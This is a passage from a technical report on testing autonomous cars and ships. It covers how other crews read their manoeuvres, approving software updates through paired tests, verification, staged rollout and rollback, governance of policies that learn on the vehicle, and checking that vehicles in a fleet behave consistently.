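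Many autonomous cars are already easy to recognise by their roof sensors or missing steering wheel, so the lamp would add little for people who want to take advantage of them. It would matter more on cars that look ordinary. In either case, the lamp signals only that software may be driving, not whether the car is about to stop. Shinde and colleagues cite studies in which a vehicle's motion was the most consistent cue to what it would do next.

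### How a bridge crew reads another ship

At sea, the other vessel's crew has minutes rather than seconds to react, but it also gets information more slowly. Its officers watch whether the compass bearing to the autonomous ship changes, which side of the ship they can see and, at night, which lights. Their radar calculates the ship's course and speed from successive positions. The IMO's performance standards allow a tracking radar up to a minute to show the trend of a ship's motion and up to three minutes to predict the motion fully, so the display lags each time the ship turns.

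This delay is one reason the COLREGs advise against a series of small changes. In the earlier crossing example, two ships were due to pass 198 metres apart after 420 seconds. If the give-way ship waits 60 seconds and then turns 5 degrees to starboard every 100 seconds, instead of making one large turn, the predicted closest approach falls to 20 metres after the first step, so the other crew would see the danger grow. Each later turn comes before the radar has had time to settle. By the time the ships were originally due to pass, the give-way ship would have turned only 20 degrees. The other crew could reasonably conclude that it had no intention of giving way, and might turn just as it finally gave way.

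One large turn is easier for another crew to read, but the size that scores best on the formula may not be the clearest to them. The 40-degree turn in that example satisfied both parts of the formula and would leave more than a kilometre between the ships. At night, however, the other crew would still see the green light on the turning ship's starboard side immediately afterwards. A turn of about 55 degrees would point its bow behind their ship, so they would see the red light on its port side instead. Officers can recognise that change at a glance, without waiting for the radar.

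Ships within sight of each other also signal their turns by sound. One short blast means a turn to starboard, and at least five short blasts mean a crew is unsure what the other ship will do or whether it is doing enough to avoid a collision. A ship without a crew has to give the first signal and recognise the second, and an assessor can test both.

Radio contact is harder to specify. A pilot might propose by radio that two ships pass starboard to starboard, contrary to the usual practice. The British coastguard agency warns against relying on radio to avoid collisions, because crews may be talking to the wrong ship and may lose time talking. But silence from a crewless ship may also cause confusion. An operator who answers from shore must not agree to a manoeuvre that the policy will not carry out. Tests should therefore include calls from the wrong ship, unclear proposals and a lost connection,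 and check that the ship's reply matches what it then does.

Local custom can also shape what crews expect. In one harbour, small ferries might routinely keep clear of large tankers even when the rules require the tanker to give way. A tanker whose policy follows the rules could then turn towards the side on which the ferry plans to pass. Testers can find such habits in recorded vessel tracks before trials begin.

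Experienced navigators can judge what the formulas miss. In a simulator, they would stand on the bridge of one ship and watch another without knowing whether a person or a policy was steering it. The tester would pause the encounter at intervals and ask what the watched ship was going to do, how sure they were and whether they would now take action themselves. The policy would fail if navigators took longer to predict its movements correctly than those of competent officers in the same encounters, or if more of them took avoiding action than with those officers. The test would include manoeuvres like the full circle that scored perfectly on Rule 17 in Pedersen and colleagues' simulations.

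Such panels are small. Even if all 20 navigators on a panel read a manoeuvre correctly, up to 14 per cent of similar navigators might still misread it, at 95 per cent confidence. If the ship will meet fishing and leisure vessels, the panel should include their skippers as well as merchant officers.

### Should the vehicle copy human habits?

The simplest way to make a vehicle predictable is to train it to behave as people do. Many human habits are lawful and help others, such as slowing early for a crossing or moving towards one side of the lane before a turn. A policy that obeys the rules but lacks these habits will surprise people needlessly. Copying them takes little effort, and developers can use the measures above to check whether it worked.

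People also speed, roll through stop signs and drive past stopped school buses. Some argue that autonomous cars should copy at least the milder offences, because a car that keeps to 50 km/h while everyone else drives at 60 forces others to brake or overtake. They have a point, since drivers respond to the traffic they expect rather than to the legal limit. But a car at 60 km/h has 44 per cent more kinetic energy than one at 50, and the people most likely to be hurt are pedestrians, who did not choose the higher speed. An operator that copied the habit would also make every car in its fleet speed.

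Shinde and colleagues also reject the idea that human-like driving is automatically safe, and warn that data from human drivers can contain unsafe habits. They say the developer must explain unusual behaviour, which seems right. If a lawful manoeuvre keeps surprising people, the developer should first change how the vehicle carries it out, for example by signalling sooner, braking more gently or turning the ship earlier and further.

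Sometimes no manoeuvre that follows the ordinary rules is both predictable and safe, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The specification can include any exception the law makes. Where the law makes none, a regulator should decide whether local custom justifies one. If a developer lets the policy learn the custom from data, the developer makes that decision without disclosing it.

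## Approving an updated policy

Before releasing an update, a developer needs to know whether the new version is better than the one in service, and which situations that the old version handled it now gets wrong. An average score can even rise while such regressions appear. In this invented example, a developer runs both versions through the same 1,000 simulated situations:

| Situation | Tests | Old version passes | New version passes | Passed before, fails now | Failed before, passes now |
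|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 600 | 570 | 594 | 3 | 27 |
| Another car cuts in | 250 | 230 | 240 | 5 | 15 |
| Turning across traffic | 100 | 94 | 95 | 4 | 5 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 50 | 48 | 41 | 8 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 970 | 20 | 48 |

The overall pass rate rises from 94.2 to 97.0 per cent, but the update introduces 20 regressions, and failures in the pedestrian tests rise from 4 to 18 per cent. These failures have little effect on the overall rate because only 50 tests involve pedestrians. With 500 pedestrian tests and the same pass rates in each category, the overall rate would fall from 94.8 to 92.3 per cent. Which version has the higher pass rate therefore depends on who chose the tests and how.

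### A benchmark for updates to driving planners

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Drive*, present ContinualDrive, a benchmark that compares each update with the version in service. They tested two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which choose a path from a list of nearby road users, a map and a route. Starting from a "deployed" version of each, they retrained it on recorded human driving from nuPlan, a public collection with its own simulator. They did this in seven steps, each with one group of scenarios, such as following another vehicle or standing in traffic, and compared four methods:

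- Full fine-tuning changes every parameter.
- Adapters are small networks added to the planner, whose own parameters stay fixed. They contain 1.6 per cent of PlanTF's parameters and 0.6 per cent of Diffusion Planner's.
- Adapters with replay also train on 512 stored examples from each earlier group.
- Adapters with gradient projection remove the part of each correction that would most disturb what the planner learned from earlier groups.

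Each planner went through each method three times, twice in the same order with different random seeds and once in reverse order, for a total of 24 core runs. The open-loop measure was the average distance between the planned and recorded paths. The closed-loop measure was nuPlan's driving score, from 0 to 1, on 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The table gives the final closed-loop scores when other road users repeat their recorded movements. The last column counts the scenarios in the first run that the deployed version passed and the final version failed, and those that the deployed version failed and the final version passed.

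| Planner and method | First run | Second seed | Reverse order | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, deployed | 0.528 | – | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.289 | 0.364 | 19 / 4 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 0.321 | 0.454 | 12 / 4 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 0.428 | 0.482 | 9 / 5 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | 0.367 | 0.510 | 9 / 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, deployed | 0.823 | – | – | – |
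| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.821 | 1 / 3 |

Li and colleagues show that the verdict on an update can depend on four choices that evaluators often leave unstated. One is whether to test in open or closed loop. Compared with the deployed version, updated versions of PlanTF had lower open-loop error in 6 of 12 runs but worse closed-loop scores in all 12. In the first run with replay, for example, the average error fell from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, while the driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. A developer who approved updates by open-loop error would have released six versions that scored lower when they controlled the car.

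The measured change also depends on which earlier version the final network is compared with. Research on continual learning usually uses the network that had just learned each group. In that comparison, PlanTF's closed-loop score showed no detectable change. Compared with the deployed version, the score fell by 0.135 on average, because most of the drop occurred while the planner was learning each group.

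Evaluators can also score only the final version or average the scores of all seven versions. For PlanTF, replay clearly outperformed plain adapters in the seven-version average, but the difference for the final version was too uncertain to show an advantage.

The order of training had the largest effect on Diffusion Planner. Its final score in the first run was 0.828 with replay and 0.318 without, compared with 0.823 for the deployed version. Nearly all of the drop without replay came from one group, vehicles standing in traffic, which was last in the training order. When the order was reversed, later updates repaired most of the damage from this group, and replay made almost no difference. Someone who tried only the reverse order could have concluded that replay was unnecessary.

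No method measurably improved on the deployed version in closed loop in any of the 24 core runs. But these runs used only 56 scenarios, so the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a score change of about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. They therefore tested the final versions from the first run on 630 scenarios. All eight scored below the deployed version, including Diffusion Planner with replay (0.820 against 0.851). Training on all seven groups at once avoided much of the loss but brought no gain.

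These results give good reason not to approve a planner on open-loop error alone, but they don't show that updates to commercial fleets are useless. Li and colleagues simulated the stream of new data by regrouping old recordings, and in five of the seven groups fewer than 5 per cent of the training samples were of the type the group was named after. They also kept the last version from each training run, while a developer would normally try several and release the best. The planners received positions of road users rather than camera images, so the benchmark did not test updates to perception.

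### Replaying old and new versions on the same situations

The most direct comparison is to run both versions in closed loop from identical starting conditions. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the situations in which the two versions get different results. In the invented pedestrian tests, the update failed eight that the old version passed, and passed one that the old version failed. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. One such result among four categories could still be luck, so the developer should run more pedestrian tests before deciding.

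Retraining a network with a different random seed also changes which scenarios it passes. In ContinualDrive, two PlanTF runs that differed only in the seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A developer can compare the number of regressions after an update with this figure to judge whether the new data caused them. Regressions caused by chance still matter, because the vehicles will run the network that has them.

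It seems reasonable to block any update with a regression that could cause serious injury, require an explanation for each other regression, and weigh those by how often the situation occurs in traffic. For a ship, a regression that leads to a late turn in a crossing would block the release, while one that adds two minutes to the voyage would not. Some people would block every update that introduces a regression. That rule is easy to audit and prevents a developer from making pedestrians less safe to get smoother motorway driving, but it seems less reasonable because rejecting the invented update would leave 48 known faults in service to avoid 20 new ones.

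Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how their employer, Waymo, decides whether to approve a release. The company reviews each release against 12 criteria. One of them compares the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. Specialists report on each method, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has blocked a deployment. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower the standard for a disappointing release. But the paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how large a regression the board would accept.

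### Choosing which tests to run again

Running every test after every update takes time, especially when the same software runs on several kinds of vehicle. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, CRISP, that uses the robustness scores from before the update to run the tests with the smallest safety margins first. If all vehicle types had similar margins in a scenario, CRISP can also test only the type with the smallest margin and apply the result to the rest.

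The researchers simulated seven vehicle types in 22 driving scenarios, running 224 tests of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in a total of 59 hours. They then applied five updates that made the software worse, for example by limiting the lane-keeping system to a tenth of its steering range.

| Update | Tests that failed | Tests run before the first failure, CRISP / random order | Failures missed at the greatest time saving |
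|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: a tenth of the braking force | 46 of 133 | 3 / 3.2 | 15% |
| Cruise control: shorter gap, weaker braking | 23 of 133 | 9 / 2.8 | 4% |
| Lane keeping: a tenth of the steering range | 33 of 91 | 1 / 4.8 | 18% |
| Lane keeping: shorter planning horizon | 25 of 91 | 1 / 2.6 | 68% |
| Lane keeping: weaker response to curves | 7 of 91 | 1 / 13.2 | 0% |

Ordering the tests usually exposed a failure early and had no drawback, because every test could still run afterwards. Skipping tests saved at most about 4 of 15 hours for cruise control and 3 of 9.5 hours for lane keeping. For one update, skipping tests would have missed two-thirds of the failures. With more cautious settings, the method still saved time on the cruise-control updates without missing any failure, but no setting did so for lane keeping in general. Finding the failures that skipping would miss is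 worth three more hours of computing.

Skipping tests is even riskier for learned policies, because retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, whereas engineers can often trace which functions a change to conventional software affects. In ContinualDrive's first run, each PlanTF update changed the pass or fail result in 26 to 29 per cent of scenarios outside the group it trained on. A developer can use old safety margins to decide which tests to run first, but should run the full set before release.

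### Proving a limit on the difference

Tests compare the old and new policies only in the situations chosen. Differential verification instead aims to prove that two networks' outputs differ by no more than a stated amount for every input in a range. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) applies it to networks that engineers have made smaller and retrained before deployment.

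Suppose an old network brakes at 0.50 times the closing speed and a new one at 0.52 times, for closing speeds up to 10 metres per second. A verifier that bounds each network separately gives a braking range of 0 to 5 metres per second squared for the old one and 0 to 5.2 for the new one. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 5.2. A differential verifier tracks the difference directly, as 0.02 times the closing speed, and so bounds it at 0.2 metres per second squared.

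If the old version met the requirement by a margin larger than this limit, the earlier proof can carry over to the new version, as with a quantised network. The method works best after small updates. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that differential methods give tighter bounds than standard verifiers when the two networks have the same architecture and similar weights.

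A small difference between the two versions can still grow in closed loop. For example, braking 0.2 metres per second squared less for three seconds puts a car 0.9 metres further forward. A small difference can also reverse a close choice between "go" and "wait", so the developer could require the new version to agree with the old one only where the old one was confident. Teuber, Kern and colleagues propose a confidence-based property that can cover large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen examples.

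Developers update a policy to change its behaviour in some situations, so a proof that nothing had changed would mean the update had failed. Differential verification is more useful for showing that behaviour stays almost the same in all other situations, provided that someone can define the range of inputs the update is meant to improve.

### Running the new version without control

In shadow mode, a vehicle runs the new version in the background while the old one drives. The new version receives real sensor data, including scenes that no simulator contains, and its mistakes can't hurt anyone. But shadow mode is an open-loop test, because the old version's commands determine what happens next.

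Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car approaches a queue at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The old version starts to brake 40 metres from the queue and stops 17.5 metres short of it. The new version starts to brake 20 metres from the queue, whatever the car's speed. In shadow mode the old version is driving, so the car has already slowed to 5 metres per second when the new version would start to brake. The log shows two seconds of disagreement and nothing alarming. If the new version had been in control, the car would still have been doing 15 metres per second at 20 metres and would have hit the queue at 5 metres per second.

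Developers should therefore simulate each disagreement from the point where it begins, with the new version in control. Shadow mode then supplies realistic scenarios for the paired replay, including ones that nobody thought to write. Shadow mode alone is especially limited at sea. If the old version turns the ship one minute into a 20-minute encounter, the remaining 19 minutes show only how the new version would respond to a situation that the old one has already resolved.

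### Staged rollout, stopping rules and rollback

A staged rollout puts the new version in control of a few vehicles first. According to Favarò and colleagues, when Waymo approves a release, it also decides which conditions to include, how quickly to extend the release across the fleet and in each city, and the maximum mileage. The mileage limit reduces the expected harm if the prediction was wrong.

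The size of each stage also determines which faults it can reveal. The following schedule is invented and assumes 200 miles per car per day:

| Stage of one week | Miles driven | Chance of meeting a fault that occurs once in 100,000 miles | Chance of meeting a fault that occurs once in a million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cars | 28,000 | 24% | 3% |
| 200 cars | 280,000 | 94% | 24% |
| 1,000 cars | 1.4 million | Almost certain | 75% |

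The first stage mostly catches common faults. The miles driven are also useful evidence only if they include the relevant situations. For example, a rollout during the school holidays reveals little about behaviour near school buses, which was the subject of a later recall of Waymo software.

Collisions are too rare to guide the early stages of a rollout. At 6.0 per million miles, the rate Waymo reported in California, 200 cars would have fewer than two in a week. Developers can monitor more frequent events, such as the autonomous car forcing the driver behind to brake hard. They should decide in advance how many of these events would stop the rollout. If a team checks the data 20 times and applies an ordinary 5 per cent significance test each time, it has about a 25 per cent chance of stopping an update that is no worse than the old version. A team under pressure to release can make the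 opposite mistake and approve a worse update by waiting until the figures look good.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows checks at any time. Suppose the old version causes 20 forced-braking events per million miles and the developer wants to stop the rollout if the new version causes 40. After n events in m million miles, the score is

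S = n·ln(40/20) − (40 − 20)·m

The developer stops the rollout if S reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, moves on to the next stage if S falls to −2.94, and otherwise keeps the number of cars the same. After 300,000 miles, 13 or more events would stop the rollout, and four or fewer would allow the next stage. After 500,000 miles, the limits would be 19 and 10. The chance of each wrong decision is about 5 per cent. On average, a decision takes about 430,000 miles (11 days with 200 cars) if the new version is no worse, and 340,000 miles (9 days) if it is twice as bad.

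The formula assumes that events are independent and that the old rate still applies, but a week of rain could raise the rate for any version. To account for this, the developer can install the new version on randomly chosen cars and compare them with cars running the old version on the same streets, although mixing versions creates other complications. The developer should stop the rollout immediately after a serious event, whatever the score.

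If the rollout stops, a rollback reinstalls the old version. This works only if the developer has kept a copy compatible with the current maps and other software. If 1,000 cars drive 200 miles a day and reinstalling takes six hours, they cover another 50,000 miles with the faulty version unless the operator suspends the service. A rollback also restores every fault that the update fixed. After a security update, it may be safer to keep the vehicles parked until a corrected version is ready.

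Small fleets at sea can't rely on these statistics, because each ship has too few encounters with others. Simulated encounters therefore have to provide most of the evidence, and officers should remain on board during the first voyages. The operator should install or roll back software in port, or at least in open water with someone ready to steer.

### What UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089 require

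UN Regulation No. 156, which dates from 2020, governs software updates in countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. A manufacturer must have a software update management system, and the approval authority certifies this system for up to three years. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must:

- identify each version of the relevant software and the vehicles that should receive an update;
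- check that the update is compatible with those vehicles;
- assess whether it affects an approved system or the vehicle's safety, and obtain a new or extended approval where necessary;
- protect the update against tampering, record it and inform the user.

If a wireless update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't address an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

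ISO 24089, a standard from 2023, describes the engineering work in more detail. It covers how an organisation plans an update campaign, prepares and checks the package, sends it to the right vehicles and deals with problems. Like the regulation, it sets requirements for the process, while other rules set the required driving performance.

Neither document states how to establish that a retrained network still behaves acceptably. A manufacturer has to assess whether an update affects an approved function, but no one can tell from the new parameters whether the car will now give way later at junctions. The manufacturer could compare the old and new versions on thousands of paired scenarios or on only a few dozen, and it would have a documented process either way. Reliable version records are still essential, because without them no one could tell which vehicles had a regression or confirm that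 a rollback had reached them all.

The two documents apply to road vehicles. The International Association of Classification Societies requires software changes to ships' onboard computer systems to be controlled and documented. The same question about learned behaviour arises for ships.

Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. A policy that changes its own parameters while driving receives no package, so it is doubtful whether the regulation's procedure would apply to it.

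### Policies that learn on the vehicle

Test results apply only to the version of the network that was tested. If 1,000 cars run the same fixed version and each drives 200 miles a day, together they cover 300,000 miles in a day and a half. If a fault never appears over that distance, this is enough to show that it occurs less than once in 100,000 miles. If each car learns separately, each has its own policy and would need more than four years to collect the same evidence, and it would have to stop learning during that time.

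A policy that keeps learning on the vehicle is difficult even to identify. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governable Individuals* that a version label or a hash (a short code computed from the parameters) describes only fixed software, since the hash no longer matches after the first change on the vehicle. They propose defining a learning robot by a signed list of what it may do. A gate outside the learned software checks the effect of each action against this list, and the robot can't gain new permissions without the operator's signature.

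The researchers disclose that they built the system they use as an example, and they say its guarantee depends on the gate judging effects correctly. This condition is hard to meet for vehicles. Every car needs permission to steer and brake, so the gate must determine whether a particular manoeuvre is safe, which is the same problem safety filters face. A fixed filter can prevent some accidents as the policy changes, but it can also hide that the policy is getting worse, so operators would have to monitor how often the filter intervenes.

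Another proposal is to approve a range of parameters in advance. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts with a policy that is already safe and a list of forbidden actions in each state. It then calculates a range for each parameter so that every policy within those ranges chooses a permitted action in every listed state. After each training step, the program moves any parameter outside its range back to the edge.

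They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes and then learn a second layout. The table shows how the policies behaved in the first layout afterwards, on average over ten runs:

| Method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Safe trips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important parameters | 94% | 60% |
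| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

All three methods also learned to complete the second layout, but the guarantee covers only the first. It also requires a finite list of states, while a car's speed and position vary continuously. An action counts as unsafe if it could cause harm in the next step, but a bad command to a ship may lead to a collision ten minutes later. Someone would first have to work out every state from which the ship can no longer avoid a collision.

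SafeAdapt builds on a method from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on image and text classifiers. The method calculates parameter ranges that keep average performance on a set of examples above a limit. The bounds become looser in deeper networks, and the early layers may have almost no freedom to change. When the examples are only a sample of real situations, the guarantee also needs an allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, this allowance is 3.9 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million examples. Even then, average performance can stay above the limit while performance in some situations gets worse.

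A simpler idea is to let the vehicle change only a few parameters. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that could help enforce such a rule. A developer can prove that an update changed only a limited number of parameters, or changed them by a limited amount, without revealing the network. In a trial on GPT-2, an older language model, checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. But the paper notes that this limits changes to the parameters, not to the model's behaviour.

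ContinualDrive shows why that matters. In the first run, training only Diffusion Planner's small adapters, without replay, did more damage than changing every parameter.

Limiting the number of parameters a vehicle can adjust is more convincing when each has a physical meaning. A car could estimate its mass and tyre grip, and a ship could estimate how quickly it responds to the rudder at its current load. The network would stay fixed, and the developer could test or verify it over the whole permitted range of estimates, such as every mass from 1,500 to 2,200 kilograms. If an estimate left the range, the vehicle would switch to its fallback. For larger changes, an operator can record data on the vehicles, train a new version centrally and take it through the same approval as any other update.

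## Checking that vehicles in a fleet behave alike

A developer tests a policy in a few vehicles, but the approved policy runs in a fleet whose vehicles differ in equipment, load and wear. The operator has to find out which of these differences change how the vehicles behave. Vehicles that behave exactly alike create a different problem, because one fault can stop them all at once.

### Where differences come from

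| Source | What it can change | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The policy or the code around it | Compare the version on each vehicle with the version it should have |
| Sensor or computer generation | What the policy observes and how fast it responds | Run the same scenes on each generation |
| Calibration and wear | Camera angle, brake response, tyre grip | Compare measurements with known landmarks, and commands with the resulting motion |
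| Load and handling, including draught and trim at sea | Stopping distance and turning | Repeat braking or turning trials at several loads |
| Maps and local rules | Where, when and how the vehicle drives | Run the same scene with each map and set of rules |
| Non-deterministic computation | Close choices, such as "go" or "wait" | Repeat the same run on the same vehicle |
| Learning on the vehicle | The policy's parameters | Compare them with the approved parameters, then test a copy |

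Most fleets run two software versions for a while during an update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that some of its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. Waymo began installing the corrected software on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. For up to two weeks, two cars of the same model could therefore respond differently to the same construction zone.

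Small calibration errors matter most at a distance. If a knock turns a camera by half a degree, an object 60 metres ahead appears about 50 centimetres to one side, which could make a cyclist at the edge of the road appear to be in the car's lane.

A ship's handling depends on its draught (how deep the hull sits in the water) and its trim (the difference in draught between bow and stern). The IMO's manoeuvring standards apply to a fully loaded ship with level trim in deep, calm water, so a ship that meets them may handle differently in ballast or in a shallow channel.

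In a simple model of steering, the turning rate rises gradually to a steady value r, and a time constant T describes how slowly it rises. After t seconds, the ship has turned by

r·(t − T·(1 − e^(−t/T)))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 0.5 degrees per second for two sister ships, but T is 20 seconds for the ship in ballast and 60 seconds for the laden ship. The ship in ballast takes 59 seconds to turn 20 degrees, and the laden ship takes 86. Krasowski and Althoff's crossing rule requires a 20-degree turn within 120 seconds of the start of the encounter. If the policy waits 60 seconds before turning, the ship in ballast meets this requirement but the laden ship does not, although both receive the same command.

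Even a single vehicle can respond differently to the same data. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can vary between runs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 1 if the processor subtracts first. If it adds the 1 first, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. Differences inside a network are usually far smaller, but they can still change a close decision.

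### A trained policy in an unfamiliar car

In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) measured how much a change of car affects a policy. They used the open-source driving simulator CARLA and two systems that rank highly on its public leaderboard, TCP and CARLA Garage. Each system has a trained agent, which drives from sensor data, and a "privileged" agent, which receives the road layout and the true positions of other road users from the simulator. All four agents drove both a Lincoln saloon and a BMW Isetta, a tiny car from the 1950s. The trained agents had learned to drive only in the Lincoln.

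Each run ended at the first violation. A run scored 1 if it had no violations, 0.70 if the vehicle ran a red light, 0.65 if it hit an object, 0.60 if it hit another vehicle and 0.50 if it hit a pedestrian.

| Agent | Change in average score in the BMW | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, trained | −0.111 | −0.131 to −0.092 |
| CARLA Garage, trained | −0.112 | −0.135 to −0.089 |
| TCP, privileged | +0.013 | +0.003 to +0.023 |
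| CARLA Garage, privileged | +0.006 | −0.003 to +0.015 |

The drop for the trained agents is large. If the violations in the Lincoln stayed the same, a drop of 0.11 means that about 22 to 37 more runs in every 100 ended in a violation. The privileged agents drove almost equally well in both cars, so the BMW was not simply harder to drive. TCP gained slightly because some scenarios started the car just in front of a red light, already committing a violation, and this happened less often with the smaller BMW.

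The trained agents had therefore probably learned habits that suited only the Lincoln, though Foster and colleagues did not separate the effects of the car's handling, size and camera view. They used a single simple town, and few operators would put a modern saloon and a 1950s microcar in the same fleet. Tesla's Cybercab and Model Y, for example, differ much less. The result is a good reason to test a policy separately in each vehicle model, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real fleet.

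### Running the same situations on each configuration

To compare two configurations, such as two generations of sensors, a developer can take the following steps:

1. Choose recorded situations and rebuild them so that both configurations start from the same positions and speeds.
2. Run each configuration several times in a closed loop.
3. Record which manoeuvre it chose, when it committed to it and how close it came to anyone else.
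4. Count how often repeated runs of the same configuration disagree. This is the background level.
5. Count how often the two configurations disagree, and compare the result with the background level.
6. Judge the differences by their consequences, then check whether the vehicles also differ in service.

The background level of variation matters because simulator runs also vary. Foster and colleagues note that pedestrians in CARLA move at random even when the tester repeats the same settings, so the tester can conclude little from a single pair of runs.

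The first step is harder when the cars have different cameras. A recording shows the scene only from the position of the camera that made it, so the developer has to recreate the images for the other camera's position. Errors in those images can then look like differences between the cars.

In an invented example, a developer runs 2,000 situations. Repeated runs of the old generation disagree in 30 of them, and the old and new generations disagree in 90. The developer sorted the possible differences by consequence and set the limits before the test:

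| Difference between the generations | Situations | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| They stop less than a metre apart, with no one near | 70 | None, but record the trend |
| One goes and the other waits, both safely | 18 | 20 |
| One keeps the required gap and the other does not | 2 | 0 |

The comparison fails because of the two situations in the last row, even though they are only a thousandth of the test. A single limit of 5 per cent disagreement would have allowed them. The developer also has to check which generation broke the rule, because the old one may need the repair.

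### Comparing rates in service

Suppose that cars with new sensors brake hard 40 times and cars with old sensors 20 times over the same total distance. (The numbers here are invented.) If the true rates were equal and the events independent, the difference between two counts a and b would have a standard deviation of about √(a + b). This gives

z = (a − b)/√(a + b) = 20/√60 ≈ 2.6

A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 1.2 to 3.4, so the new cars seem to brake hard more often.

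However, the sensors may not be the reason. The two groups may have driven on different routes:

| | New sensors: distance and events | Old sensors: distance and events | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 60,000 km, 36 | 20,000 km, 12 | 6 per 10,000 km |
| Suburbs | 40,000 km, 4 | 80,000 km, 8 | 1 per 10,000 km |
| Total | 100,000 km, 40 | 100,000 km, 20 | – |

On each type of route, the two groups brake hard equally often. The totals differ only because the new cars spent more time in the city centre. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both which vehicle is driving and what happens to it. Weather can confound the comparison too, for example if the new cars entered service in a rainy month.

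The best remedy is to assign vehicles to routes at random, so that both groups face the same streets and weather on average. If that is impractical, the operator can compare the groups separately for each type of route and weather. Foster and colleagues drew a diagram of what can cause what to work out which factors the analysis must account for. As a check, they repeated their comparison with half the data, in which the Lincoln and the BMW never drove the same route. The trained agents' scores fell by 0.115 and 0.102, close to the original results.

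A comparison between groups can still miss a single faulty vehicle. Suppose that ten similar cars drive equal distances on the same routes and brake hard 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 14 times, a mean of 5. If the cars differed only by chance, the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, divided by the mean, would exceed 16.9 only 5 per cent of the time. Here it is 102/5 = 20.4. The last car contributes 16.2 of that, so a mechanic should inspect it first. A high count is a reason to inspect a car but does not prove a fault, because in a fleet of 1,000 sound cars, about ten would exceed a limit that each had a 1 per cent chance of exceeding.

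### Proving a property for a range of vehicles

Tests at a few loads leave the loads in between unchecked. A proof can cover them all if the engineer adds the vehicle's parameters, p, to the equations as quantities that are unknown but constant:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t), p), for every p in P

P is the permitted range of parameter values, such as every mass between empty and fully loaded. The verifier starts from every combination of initial state and parameter value in P, so the reachable set covers every run of every vehicle in that range.

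For the two sister ships, P could be all values of T from 20 to 60 seconds. A larger T always makes the 20-degree turn slower, so the worst case is 86 seconds. To meet the 120-second deadline at every load, the policy must begin turning within 34 seconds instead of 60. This leaves less time to establish that the encounter is real and makes a ship in ballast turn earlier than necessary. The developer could prove the rule separately for each load class, but then each ship would need a reliable way to determine its load class.

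Checking only the two ends of the range isn't always enough. A learned policy can work with the lightest and heaviest loads but fail in between, because its commands may not change steadily as the vehicle's motion changes. A verifier can divide the range into parts and bound the policy's behaviour in each, as it does with other inputs.

Vehicles in a fleet can all be proven safe and still behave differently. To prove that they behave alike, an engineer can put two copies of the vehicle with different parameters into one model, start them in the same situation and prove a limit on how much their behaviour differs. For example, the engineer might prove that the two never begin a turn more than 20 seconds apart.

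### When identical vehicles fail together

Suppose each of 1,000 vehicles has a probability of 0.001 of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether or not the vehicles fail for the same reason. The variance, which measures how widely the number varies around this average, depends heavily on the cause. With N vehicles and a failure probability p, it is

Np(1 − p) = 0.999 if the failures are independent

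N²p(1 − p) = 999 if all the vehicles always fail together

Real fleets fall in between. The middle column of the next table assumes that a tenth of each vehicle's failure probability comes from a cause that stops the whole fleet.

| | Independent | One-tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | About 1 | About 100 | About 999 |
| Chance of a day without failures | 37% | 41% | 99.9% |
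| Chance that the whole fleet fails on a given day | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

On most days, the fleet with fully shared failures looks the most reliable. It has a 69 per cent chance of going a year without a failure, so an operator can't use a clean record to rule out a shared fault.

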